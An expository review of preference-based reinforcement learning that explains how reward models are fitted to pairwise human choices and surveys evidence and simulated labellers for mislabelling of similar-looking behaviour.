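# Labelling errors on similar behaviour in preference-based reinforcement learning, and population-based remedies

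## How an agent learns from pairwise human choices

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) trains an agent, such as the controller of a simulated robot, from people's comparisons of its behaviour. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A neural network learns from many such choices to predict which behaviour people prefer, and the agent then practises until its behaviour scores well according to those predictions. The method suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily define it with a formula.

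The agent learns its goal only from these choices, so mistakes in them matter. People tend to make mistakes when the two clips look alike, and as an agent refines one way of doing a task, its clips look more and more alike. One proposed remedy is to train several agents at once instead of the usual one, with extra reward for behaving differently from each other.

### Rewards, written and learned

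Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each time step $t$ the agent receives a state $s_t$, a list of numbers describing the situation (for a walking robot, the positions and speeds of its joints), and picks an action $a_t$, such as how hard to drive each joint. The policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The environment then moves to a new state and issues a reward $r_t$, a single number. One run from a starting state to a last step is an episode, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, give the usual statement of the aim, which is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

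$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

A hand-written reward function can seem plausible and still produce the wrong behaviour. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated two-legged walker on the task's hand-written reward, and it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. When they replaced that reward with 200 human comparisons, the walker learned to walk on both legs.

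Before deep networks were used to learn from comparisons, Riad Akrour and co-workers (2012, 2014) asked for preferences between whole runs of an agent, on problems small enough for a reward built from hand-coded features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the hand-coded features with a neural network and the whole runs with clips of one or two seconds. A person took three to five seconds on average to compare two clips. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 answers per task nearly matched agents that had the true reward. The deep-learning version of PbRL began with this paper, and PEBBLE keeps its framework.

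### The loop

Training alternates between questions and practice:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and the program stores every step.
2. The program cuts segments out of the stored behaviour. A segment is a short stretch, 50 time steps in PEBBLE's walking and running tasks.
3. It puts pairs of segments to a labeller (a person, or a program standing in for one). Each pair is a query: which of these is better?
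4. It fits the reward model, the network that predicts rewards, to all the answers so far.
5. It recalculates the reward of every stored step with the updated reward model.
6. It trains the policy on the recalculated rewards, and the agent goes back to acting.

On the simpler walking and running tasks, PEBBLE issued a round of queries every 20,000 steps, or roughly every 20 episodes. The largest budget for these tasks was 1,400 queries, enough for ten rounds of 140.

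The labeller has to keep answering questions throughout training. As the policy improves, the agent reaches situations that no earlier labelled clip covered, and the reward model's predictions there are unreliable. Christiano and colleagues tried asking all the questions at the start and got poor results. In the video game Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The drawback of asking questions during training is that the agent's current behaviour determines what the labeller sees.

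### From choices to a reward: the Bradley–Terry model

A labeller's answer contains no numbers, only an order. To get from orders to rewards, PbRL borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write $\hat r(s,a)$ for the reward that the model predicts for one step, and add it up over a segment $\sigma$ to get the segment's predicted return. The predicted chance that a labeller prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^0$ is then

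$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0]=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1,a_t^1)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s_t^0,a_t^0)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1,a_t^1)}$$

The probability that a person chooses one behaviour over the other depends only on the difference between their returns. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

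If the model predicts a return of 3 for $\sigma^1$ and 2 for $\sigma^0$, the formula gives a probability of $e^3/(e^3+e^2) \approx 20.1/27.5$, or 0.73. Returns of 103 and 102 would give the same probability, so the data cannot determine the zero point of the learned reward. The reward's scale does matter, because doubling the original returns to 6 and 4 raises the probability to 0.88.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network until such probabilities agree with the labels. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the set $D$ of labelled queries:

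$$L=-\mathbb{E}_{(\sigma^0,\sigma^1,y)\sim D}\Big[y(0)\log P[\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1]+y(1)\log P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0]\Big]$$

The label $y$ records the labeller's answer. If the labeller prefers $\sigma^1$, then $y(1)=1$ and $y(0)=0$. If the labeller judges the two segments equal, both values are one half. If the labeller cannot tell, the program discards the query.

If $\sigma^1$ really is the better segment in the pair with returns 3 and 2, a labeller who picks it produces a loss of $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31. A labeller who mistakenly picks $\sigma^0$ produces a loss of $-\ln 0.27$, about 1.31. The mistaken label's loss is higher by exactly 1, which is the gap between the two predicted returns, and this holds for any pair. Training can lower that loss only by shrinking or reversing a gap that was correct. A tie gives a loss of 0.81 and also pulls the two returns together, because its loss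 is lowest at a probability of one half.

For predicted returns of 3 and 2.9, the probability of choosing the higher is 0.52, and the losses are 0.64 for the right label and 0.74 for the wrong one. The formula therefore implies that labels are unreliable when returns are close. But how close they must be depends on the scale of the learned reward, which comes from the same labels.

To allow for carelessness, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers 10 per cent of queries at random, whether the pair is easy or hard to judge. This assumption lowers the 0.73 above to 0.71 and caps the loss on any one label at about 3.

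Each answer covers a whole segment, but the reward model has to score single steps. The label doesn't show which of the 50 steps led to the preference, so the network can only learn this from many comparisons. Still, Christiano and colleagues found longer clips more useful per clip than single frames, though less useful per frame, and Lee and colleagues also got better results from longer segments than from single steps.

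### Reusing old experience

A replay buffer stores past steps, each with its state, action, reward and following state. An algorithm that can learn from the buffer needs far less new experience than one that must collect fresh experience for nearly every update. In PbRL, however, the stored rewards came from earlier versions of the reward model, so they go out of date with every round of labels. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using algorithms that learn only from fresh experience.

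Lee and colleagues' method, PEBBLE, keeps the old data and uses the new reward model to recompute the reward for every stored state and action after each round of labels. This takes computation but no human time or further practice. Relabelling alone considerably improved performance on a four-legged walking task.

PEBBLE trains its policy with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes in detail. A critic network learns from the replay buffer to estimate the reward that will follow each action, and the policy, called the actor network, shifts towards actions the critic rates highly. The algorithm adds a bonus for entropy (randomness in the choice of actions), so the agent keeps trying alternatives that look about equally good.

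### Several reward models instead of one

A single reward network gives no measure of how uncertain its predictions are. The usual remedy is a reward ensemble, in which several networks learn from the same set of labels and their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues trained three networks, each on its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement so that some labels were repeated and others left out. They put the three outputs on a common scale and averaged them to get the reward for the policy.

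The ensemble also helps choose queries. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which the networks' predictions varied most. If three networks predict the chance of preferring the left clip as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, either answer will be far from at least one prediction. If they predict 0.73, 0.72 and 0.74, the networks will probably learn little from the answer.

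PEBBLE also has three networks, but by default it picks the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to one half. This rule can select different pairs from one based on disagreement, because when all three networks predict 0.5, they agree completely but their predictions are as uncertain as possible. The networks may not yet have learned to predict the preference for such a pair, or its segments may really be equally good, in which case a person will also find it hard to choose between them.

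The evidence for choosing queries in these ways is mixed. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing by disagreement hurt performance in some tasks. Lee and colleagues saw gains from both rules on the four-legged robot but none on the simpler walking and running figures. An ensemble can reveal a gap in the labels only if its networks disagree there. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) doubt that they disagree enough in *PB²*, a paper on training a population of agents.

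### Practice before the first question

At the start of training the policy is random, and a simulated robot under a random policy mostly twitches. Clips of twitching are hard to compare and cover few states. PEBBLE therefore begins with unsupervised pretraining, a phase of 10,000 steps without labels in which the agent earns reward for novelty alone. The reward for a state $s_t$ is

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t)=\log \lVert s_t-s_t^{k}\rVert$$

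where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s_t$ among all the states in the replay buffer. A state far from anything in the buffer earns a lot, and a state in a crowded region earns little. Maximising this quantity approximately maximises the entropy of the states that the agent visits. That differs from the entropy bonus in soft actor-critic, which concerns actions. An agent can choose its actions quite randomly and still hover around one spot.

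By the first round of questions, the agent has varied movements to show. PEBBLE keeps this experience and relabels it with the learned reward, along with everything else in the buffer. When Lee and colleagues added the same pretraining to their reimplementation of the 2017 method, that method performed better on the walker and the four-legged robot. The full version of PEBBLE, with 1,400 queries, matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. But once the labels begin, the novelty reward stops and the policy trains on the learned reward, so only the bonus for random actions still encourages variety.

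### Test tasks with a hidden reward

Researchers mostly compare these methods using a program instead of a human labeller. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for PbRL, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain that human answers come too slowly for testing many algorithms repeatedly, and that nobody can look up a person's own reward function to grade the result. The experimenter therefore takes a task that already has a hand-written reward and hides that reward from the agent. The program answers each query by comparing the true returns of the two segments, and at the end the experimenter scores the agent by the true reward. Measurement is quick and exact, but the tasks do not strictly need human preferences, and the labeller makes no mistakes unless the experimenter deliberately adds them.

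Many of the walking and running tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), which *dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020) describes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and episodes last 1,000 steps, so returns run from 0 to 1,000. A perfect score is usually out of reach, but a return below 800 is clearly short of the best possible. The Cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in two dimensions, earns reward in proportion to its forward speed, up to 10 metres per second. The Walker earns reward for keeping its torso upright and high enough, and for moving forward. The Quadruped has four legs with three actuators each, and is the hardest of the three to control.

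The manipulation tasks come from Meta-World, which has 50 of them, all for one simulated robot arm that opens doors, presses buttons or sweeps objects into a hole. The reward at each step ranges from 0 to 10 and increases as the arm reaches, grasps and places. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) scores agents by success rate instead, because the size of the reward does not directly show whether the arm completed the task. Success typically means that the object ends up close to its goal, for example within 5 centimetres. An older set of Meta-World rewards reached about 1,200 on one task, and McLean and colleagues warn that results from the two sets are not comparable. These tasks require many labels, with PEBBLE's budgets ranging from 2,500 queries for the easier ones to 50,000 for the harder.

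Small navigation tasks are at the other extreme, with budgets of 20 queries or fewer. Driss and colleagues use a ten-by-ten square that the agent crosses from one corner to the opposite one, where the true reward is minus the distance to the goal. They also use a maze with a hand-made reward that guides the agent along the corridors, because heading straight for the goal would run it into a wall. These tasks are far from robotics, but one can draw every path in a single picture and see where the agent has never been.

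### Few labels, and close pairs

The agent has few labels to learn from. For the Cheetah, Driss and colleagues allow 100 queries in a run of 500,000 steps. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, so the agent has to learn what its labeller wants from at most 100 bits, and each wrong answer makes 1 per cent of the labels wrong. Errors are most likely on close pairs, queries whose two segments have nearly equal true returns, because people often answer inconsistently when behaviours are similar. For example, the Cheetah earns a reward of 25 over a 50-step segment at a steady 5 metres per second, and 26 at 5.2 metres per second. To label that pair correctly, a person would have to notice a 4 per cent difference in speed between two clips of about a second each.

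## How often people mislabel similar behaviour, and how simulations imitate it

In two small experiments, people mislabelled pairs of clips more often when the clips' true returns were closer. Some labels in larger human datasets also conflict with the hand-written reward, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with similarity. Most tests replace people with programs, which imitate only some of these mistakes and differ in how they label close pairs.

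### Human labels at different return gaps

*S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that uses skills learned in advance to produce distinguishable clips. The researchers also tested directly how similarity between clips affects human labels. They grouped pairs of 1.5-second clips (50 time steps each) by the difference in true return and collected 60 labels at each difference. Labellers watched both clips and picked the one that better met a written instruction. Their choices matched the true reward less often as the difference in return shrank.

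The authors did the labelling, knew the tasks well, and had instructions that closely followed the hand-written rewards. For the running Walker, they had to prefer an upright figure to a fallen one, then the faster of two upright figures, and then, if the speeds were close, the one that covered more distance. A newcomer told only that the robot should run would probably make more mistakes. The authors also expected the effect they found, so they were not ideal subjects. With only 60 labels, a measured match rate of 80 per cent would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. The experiment is better evidence that accuracy falls as the gap narrows than it is for any particular error rate.

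Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, repeated the check and let the labellers skip pairs they could not judge. CLARIFY is a method for offline PbRL, in which the agent learns from a fixed store of recorded behaviour, and it tries to pick pairs that people can tell apart. The researchers used return gaps of 300, 100 and 10 for two Meta-World tasks, turning a dial and hammering a nail, and gaps of 30, 10 and 1 for the Walker walking task. In all three tasks, these gaps are 60, 20 and 2 per cent of the highest possible return over 50 steps.

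The labellers, again the authors, judged 20 pairs per gap over three random seeds. As the gap widened, they skipped fewer pairs and their answers matched the true reward more often. The option to skip therefore did not remove the problem, because at small gaps people were less accurate even on the pairs they felt able to judge.

Mu and colleagues also report how accurately people labelled pairs while an agent was learning. They used the Walker walking task, with 100 human labels per run and three runs for each way of choosing pairs. When OPRL, an older offline method, chose the pairs on which its reward ensemble disagreed most, the labellers gave a preference for 53 per cent of them, and 67 per cent of those preferences matched the true reward. When CLARIFY chose the pairs, the figures were 63 and 87 per cent. The same people on the same task therefore gave wrong preferences about a third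 of the time with OPRL's pairs and about an eighth of the time with CLARIFY's.

Some of these mismatches may arise because the labelling instructions and the reward function weigh the criteria differently, rather than because labellers misperceive the clips. The CLARIFY instructions for the Walker put stability first, speed second and posture third, whereas a reward function combines everything into one number. If one clip shows a slightly steadier Walker and the other a much faster one, a labeller who follows the instructions perfectly picks the first, but the second may have the higher reward.

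### Labels from a crowd

Those labels came from a few researchers judging their own tasks. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) instead collected about 280,000 answers from 2,033 paid participants in 46 countries. The tasks were to make the simulated Walker stand, walk and run. In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips. They could choose either clip, call the two equal, or answer "cannot tell". The majority answer became the label, and the researchers discarded a pair if most people could not tell, which happened to at most 27 pairs in a round. They then compared the crowd's labels with those of a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true return.

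The agent had learned nothing about any of the three tasks before the first round, so the researchers could show the same clips for each. The majority matched the program on 71 per cent of pairs for standing, 75 per cent for walking and 58 per cent for running.

The crowd picked the worse clip in fewer than 42 per cent of pairs, because the mismatches in the last figure include pairs that the crowd called equal. The program calls a tie only when two returns are identical, which never happened in that round, so every tie from the crowd counts as a mismatch.

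A majority vote of 50 people should also filter out most individual mistakes. If each person independently picked the better of two clips 60 per cent of the time, the majority would be right on about 90 per cent of pairs. Mismatches at the observed rate therefore need a cause that affects many people at once. Either the clips were too alike to rank, or people judged standing and running by a shared standard that the reward function did not include.

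Later rounds give some support to both explanations. Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement among the labellers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, but the labellers' agreement with the program did not rise. That agreement dropped in the second round, sharply for standing and running and less sharply for walking, and it dropped again for walking in the last two rounds. If the labellers had simply been making more random mistakes, they would also have agreed less with each other.

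For walking and running, ties became more common again after 110,000 training steps, and by the last round they were about as common as preferences. This would be expected if a practised agent produces clips of roughly equal quality. But the researchers did not sort the pairs by return gap or appearance, so the results for close pairs can't be separated from the rest.

The policies trained on the two sets of labels did about equally well until the questions ended at 190,000 steps. From then on, agents trained on crowd labels earned 61 per cent of the return of an agent trained on the true reward for standing, 80 per cent for walking and 53 per cent for running. Agents trained on synthetic labels earned 96, 91 and 60 per cent. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people have trouble guiding an agent once its behaviour resembles the target. That is plausible, although clips that resemble the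 target need not resemble each other. The comparison also favours the synthetic labels, because the same hand-written reward produced them and graded the results. In the paper's example, the agent that learned to walk from crowd labels actually runs, with both feet off the ground at one point.

After the first round alone, the crowd's labels instead gave better policies than the program's in all three tasks. The difference was largest for walking, where policies reached 87 per cent of the comparison agent's return with the crowd's labels and 69 per cent with the program's. The crowd's ties may have helped, since the program picked one clip as better in every pair of near-random clips. Keeping only the 100 pairs on which people agreed most gave worse policies than keeping 100 at random for standing and walking, and about equally good ones for running.

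### When most labels contradict the reward

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, checked human labels from an earlier project, Preference Transformer. The labels were for a task in the Adroit benchmark in which a simulated robot hand has to turn a pen to a target orientation. In the pen-human dataset, 60 per cent of the labels contradicted the true reward, and in pen-cloned, 55 per cent did.

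Difficulty in telling clips apart cannot explain such figures, because a person who sees no difference and guesses will be wrong only half the time on average. People who consistently do worse than that must be responding to something they can see that the reward counts differently. For example, they may have preferred a hand that turned the pen smoothly to one that held it still near the right angle.

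Chance could explain part of the excess if the samples were small. If 100 labels were assigned by coin toss, 60 or more would be wrong about 3 per cent of the time, and 55 or more about 18 per cent. The pen-cloned figure is therefore much weaker evidence of a different criterion than the pen-human figure is, unless the dataset is large.

The labels were still usable. Yang and colleagues' own method scored 70 on pen-human and 89 on pen-cloned when trained on them, while LiRE, another offline method, scored 4.5 and 14 with the same labels. But high scores don't prove that the labels matched the reward. Agents that learn from a fixed set of good recordings sometimes perform well even with a wrong reward, because they stay close to the recorded behaviour. Researchers call this the survival instinct, and Yang and colleagues chose DMControl for their main tests partly to avoid it.

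Other sources give lower rates. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports that people mislabelled between 5 and 10 per cent of pairs from Atari video games. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) takes 25 per cent as a realistic rate of disagreement between human labellers, citing two papers on language models. The corresponding error rate is lower if labellers err independently. Two labellers who each err at rate $e$ disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability $2e(1-e)$, so 25 per cent disagreement corresponds to an error rate of about 15 per cent each.

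Mislabelling rates range from 5 to 60 per cent, depending on the task, the labellers, the pairs being compared and whether a tie counts as a mistake. Anyone simulating a human labeller has to decide which of these mistakes the program should make.

### The six B-Pref labellers

Most later designs start from the B-Pref benchmark, in which Lee and colleagues wrote one program with five settings. Given a pair of segments, the program first decides whether to skip the query and then whether to call a tie. If it does neither, it draws a preference at random from the Bradley–Terry model, with a weighted sum of the true rewards $r$ in place of each segment's predicted return:

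$$\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $H$ is the length of the segment. The rationality constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the program picks the higher return: at 0 it guesses, and as $\beta$ grows without limit it always picks correctly. A $\gamma$ below 1 gives more weight to the end of the clip. Finally, the program may flip the label with a fixed probability. Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time, which gives six labellers:

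- Oracle always picks the segment with the higher true return.
- Stoc, short for stochastic, follows the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta=1$, so it errs more often when returns are close.
- Mistake is Oracle with 10 per cent of its answers flipped, whatever the pair.
- Skip discards the query if even the better segment has a return below a threshold.
- Equal answers (0.5, 0.5), a tie, if the two returns differ by less than a threshold.
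- Myopic always picks the higher weighted return, with $\gamma=0.9$.

In a 50-step segment, the last ten steps carry about 65 per cent of Myopic's weight. Suppose one clip earns 1 per step for 25 steps and 0.6 per step afterwards, and another earns 0.77 on every step. The first has a return of 40 and the second 38.5, but Myopic always prefers the second because the first earns less at the end. Asking the same question again would not correct this mistake, because it is systematic.

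Skip has little to do with similarity, because its formula tests only how low the returns are. Two clips with nearly the same high return get an answer, while two poor clips are discarded even if one is clearly better. Lee and colleagues nevertheless describe Skip as passing over queries with similar behaviours when they discuss their results.

The thresholds for Skip and Equal grow as the agent improves, because a fixed number would suit one task and not another. The rule is

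$$\delta=\frac{H}{T}\,R_{\text{avg}}\times 0.1$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the current policy's average return. An agent that averages 400 over 1,000 steps averages 20 over a 50-step segment, and the threshold is a tenth of that, or 2. At an average of 800 the threshold is 4. Early in training, when the agent earns almost nothing, Equal therefore calls a tie only for minute differences. Metcalf and colleagues' crowd behaved differently, since people agreed with each other least in the first round.

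Later papers adjust these designs. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) calls a tie when returns differ by less than 0.5 per cent of the agent's recent average return. If that average is taken over whole episodes of 1,000 steps, this threshold is the same as B-Pref's, because a twentieth of a tenth is 0.5 per cent. Its version of Mistake reverses the labels of a randomly chosen tenth of the queries.

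Lee and colleagues noted that users could combine several of these faults in one labeller, and *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) does so. Its noisy labeller weights the steps of a segment, skips pairs of poor segments, labels near-equal pairs as ties, draws the remaining answers from a Bradley–Terry model and then flips some of them. The paper sets the skip and tie thresholds relative to the average return of all segments in its pool.

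### Rules written for close pairs

Stoc and Equal both behave differently when returns are close, but neither simply guesses when two returns fall within a set distance. Three later labellers have a separate rule for close pairs, though they differ in what they compare and how they answer.

The labeller in *S-EPOA* guesses. It looks up the two whole episodes from which the segments came, and if their true returns are close, it picks a segment at random:

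$$\left|R(\tau_0)-R(\tau_1)\right|<\epsilon\,R_{\text{avg}}$$

Here $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$ are the episodes, and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the average return of the ten most recent episodes. Mu and colleagues used $\epsilon$ values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on the walking and running tasks and 0.2 on Meta-World. They require the two segments to come from different episodes because the difference would otherwise always be zero.

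The paper compares whole episodes on the grounds that people judge a policy by its overall effectiveness, but a labeller sees only the clips. If an agent has an average return of 700 and $\epsilon=0.1$, the threshold is 70. Two segments with returns of 40 and 10 may come from episodes that earned 700 and 720. The program then labels the pair at random, even though one clip shows good running and the other mostly shows a fall. In the opposite case, two nearly identical segments from episodes that earned 700 and 400 always get the correct label. The paper's experiment with human labellers, which sorted pairs by the return of the segments, does not support either result.

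Mu and colleagues call $\epsilon$ the error rate, but the share of wrong labels can be higher or lower than $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.3$ and pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement, the program could tell the two behaviours apart in only 24 to 36 per cent of queries in the four walking and running tasks. It answered the rest at random and got half of those wrong, so 32 to 38 per cent of its labels were errors. That is close to the 33 per cent that human labellers got wrong on pairs chosen by disagreement in the CLARIFY experiment.

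The labeller in *CLARIFY* compares the segments themselves and skips a pair when the gap is small:

$$\left|R(\sigma_0)-R(\sigma_1)\right|<\epsilon\,H\,r_{\text{avg}}$$

Here $r_{\text{avg}}$ is the average reward per step in the recorded data, so $H\,r_{\text{avg}}$ is the average return of a segment. The threshold parameter $\epsilon$ is set to 0.5 or 0.7, far above the 0.1 used in B-Pref. This rule depends on the gap between returns and not on how low they are, which is the reverse of B-Pref's Skip. LiRE's labeller also applies a threshold to the gap, but it labels pairs below the threshold as equal and keeps them.

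Mu and colleagues' human labels allow a rough check of the CLARIFY rule. On the Walker walking task with $\epsilon=0.5$, the program skipped 84 per cent of the pairs chosen by OPRL, while human labellers skipped 47 per cent. When they did answer, the program was always right and the people were right two times out of three. The two sets of pairs were not identical, because each run trained its own reward model, but the difference is large.

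In *PB²*, Driss and colleagues assign a random preference when

$$|R_1-R_2|<\epsilon\,\max(R_1,R_2)$$

and otherwise prefer the higher return. They test $\epsilon$ at 0, 0.05 and 0.1. The threshold depends on the pair itself and not on the agent's average. At $\epsilon=0.05$, two segments with returns of 50 and 48 get a coin toss, while two with returns of 2 and 1.8 always get the right label, although their gap is only a tenth as large.

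Driss and colleagues attribute this rule to B-Pref's Equal labeller, but Equal labels close pairs (0.5, 0.5) and never prefers the worse segment, whereas PB²'s labeller prefers it in half of those pairs. Because the cross-entropy loss is linear in the label values, coin tosses and ties would have the same average effect on the reward model over a very large number of labels. With 100 queries for the Cheetah, a run of unlucky tosses is unlikely to average out. A test with PB²'s labeller is therefore harsher than one with Equal, and their results are not interchangeable.

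### One pair under every rule

Suppose an agent averages a return of 400 per 1,000-step episode, and the program compares two 50-step segments with true returns of 40 and 38.5. The table gives each labeller's answer for this pair and its chance of error on an easy pair with returns of 40 and 20.

| Labeller and setting | Answer for 40 and 38.5 | Chance of preferring 38.5 | Chance of error for 40 and 20 |
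|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Prefers 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Stoc, β = 1 | Usually prefers 40 | 18% | Almost 0 |
| Mistake, 10% flipped | Usually prefers 40 | 10% | 10% |
| Skip, threshold 2 | Prefers 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal, threshold 2 | Tie | 0 | 0 |
| Myopic, γ = 0.9 | Depends on how the clips end | 0 or 100% | 0 or 100% |
| S-EPOA, ε = 0.1 | Coin toss if the episodes' returns differ by less than 40 | 50% or 0 | 50% or 0 |
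| CLARIFY, ε = 0.5 | Skips, as the gap is below 10 | 0 | 0 |
| PB², ε = 0.05 | Coin toss, as the gap is below 2 | 50% | 0 |

The figure for Stoc comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the better segment a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or 0.82, of being preferred when the gap is 1.5. A combined design might also flip 10 per cent of the labeller's answers, which would raise the error rate from 18 to about 25 per cent.

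Stoc's behaviour depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. On Meta-World, where rewards are ten times as large, the corresponding returns would be 400 and 385. The gap of 15 gives an error rate of about 3 in 10 million at $\beta=1$, so Stoc behaves almost exactly like Oracle there. Rescaling the rewards doesn't affect PB²'s rule, because its threshold scales with the returns.

None of these simulated error patterns closely resembles the human one. In the CLARIFY experiment, people became more accurate as the gap grew from the smallest to the largest, which implies that they still made some mistakes at the middle gap, which was 10 on the Walker. PB²'s labeller makes none at that gap, even at $\epsilon=0.1$, because the total reward for a 50-step segment is at most 50, so the threshold is at most 5. Stoc makes almost none either. With $\beta$ lowered to 0.22, Stoc would mislabel 10 per cent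 of pairs at a gap of 10 and 45 per cent at a gap of 1. Its error rate would then fall more gradually as the gap grew, perhaps more as people's does, but researchers would need more than 20 human labels per gap to fit $\beta$.

### Negative returns

If both returns are negative, PB²'s threshold is negative too, because it is $\epsilon$ times the larger return. The gap between two returns is never negative, so the coin toss never happens, even when the returns are identical. For returns of −300 and −301 with $\epsilon=0.05$, the gap is 1 and the threshold is −15.

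This happens because the threshold depends on where the reward function puts zero, which is arbitrary. For the pair with returns of 40 and 38.5, subtracting 1 from the reward at every step changes the returns to −10 and −11.5. The clips are the same and their returns still differ by 1.5, so the Bradley–Terry probabilities do not change, but PB²'s labeller switches from choosing at random to answering correctly every time. Adding 1 per step instead gives returns of 90 and 88.5 and raises the threshold from 2 to 4.5. The thresholds for Equal, S-EPOA and CLARIFY have the same weakness, since each is a fraction of an average return.

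DMControl rewards are never negative, so this problem does not affect PB²'s tests on walking and running. It could affect the ten-by-ten navigation task, where the true reward is minus the distance to the goal. For that task, Driss and colleagues instead use a labeller that prefers the segment with more progress towards the goal and answers at random when the difference in progress is below the threshold. Progress is usually positive but is negative when the agent moves away from the goal. If the threshold is again a fraction of the larger value, the labeller still answers correctly whenever the agent moves away from the goal in both segments.

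### Similar returns and similar appearance

Every rule these simulations use for close pairs measures similarity by return. People see the clips, not their returns, and two clips with the same return can look quite different.

In the Walker walking task, for example, the reward for speed reaches its maximum at the target walking speed and stays there for anything faster, so an upright walk and an upright run can earn nearly equal returns. A person can distinguish them at a glance, and someone who has been asked for a walk will consistently choose the walk. PB²'s labeller would choose between them at random, and Equal would label them equally preferable. The reward function cannot separate the two gaits at all. Human labels sometimes fail to do so as well, as shown by the crowd-trained agent that ran when it should have walked.

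Conversely, two clips may look alike but have very different returns. A Meta-World reward rises when the arm grasps an object, but in a short clip, a gripper closed around a small object may look much like one closed beside it. A program that compares the returns would always answer correctly, while a person might have to guess.

Mu and colleagues sorted their pairs by return alone, as did the later CLARIFY experiment. Clips with close returns probably often looked alike too, especially in tasks like Cheetah, where speed determines the reward and is also the most visible difference. Neither experiment can therefore show whether similar returns or similar appearance caused the mistakes. Researchers would have to vary the two separately, for instance by asking people about pairs that look different but have the same return.

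A population of agents that earn extra reward for behaving differently should produce clips that look different, which may well help a person compare them. But PB²'s simulated labeller gives more accurate answers only if the clips' returns differ too.

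## What errors on close pairs do to the learned reward

A wrong label usually does less damage on a close pair than on a clear one. It can still spoil training, because labels are few and the reward network is flexible enough to fit the wrong ones. An agent may also improve in steps too small for a labeller to judge.

### How one label moves the model

Write $\Delta$ for the predicted return of $\sigma^1$ minus that of $\sigma^0$, and $p$ for the predicted probability that the labeller prefers $\sigma^1$. Shorten the label value $y(1)$ to $y$, which is then 1, 0 or, for a tie, 0.5. The slope of the cross-entropy loss is

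$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta}=p-y$$

Training moves $\Delta$ against this slope, so each label changes the gap in proportion to $y-p$. If the model already predicts the correct gap of 1.5 for the pair with true returns of 40 and 38.5, then $p=0.82$. A correct label widens the gap with a weight of 0.18, while a wrong label narrows it with a weight of 0.82, more than four times as large. On a pair with a gap of 20, a correct label has almost no effect and a wrong one narrows the gap with a weight of nearly 1.

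This formula does not include the true gap between the returns. A labeller who always picks the behaviour with the higher return gives the same label whether the returns are 40 and 38.5 or 40 and 20. Training keeps widening the predicted gap for both pairs, so something else has to limit it. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues keep each predicted reward between −1 and 1, which limits the predicted gap over 50 steps to 100.

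### Coin tosses in large and small datasets

If a labeller tosses a coin on a share $q$ of the queries and answers the rest correctly, $q/2$ of all labels are wrong on average, or 15 per cent when $q=0.3$. The coin-toss labels average one half, so the average push on the predicted reward gap is $0.5-p$, where $p$ is the model's predicted preference probability. This push is zero only when $p=0.5$. With unlimited labels, the predicted gap for such a pair, considered alone, shrinks to zero. The model then makes the small error of treating two nearly equal segments as exactly equal.

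Suppose instead that the same 15 per cent of errors are spread evenly over all pairs. Labellers then prefer the better segment 85 per cent of the time on every pair, and the predicted gap for each pair, again fitted separately, approaches $\ln(0.85/0.15)\approx 1.73$. This understates clear differences but orders even close pairs correctly. With enough data, evenly spread errors therefore obscure less about close pairs than labelling those pairs at random does.

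*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives an idea of how much data might be enough. Its 300,000 labels followed the Bradley–Terry model, so errors were most common where rewards were close, and 33.6 per cent of the labels were wrong. The scaling trend found with clean labels persisted, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper attributes this to noisy labels requiring more comparisons before the errors average out and the trend becomes clear.

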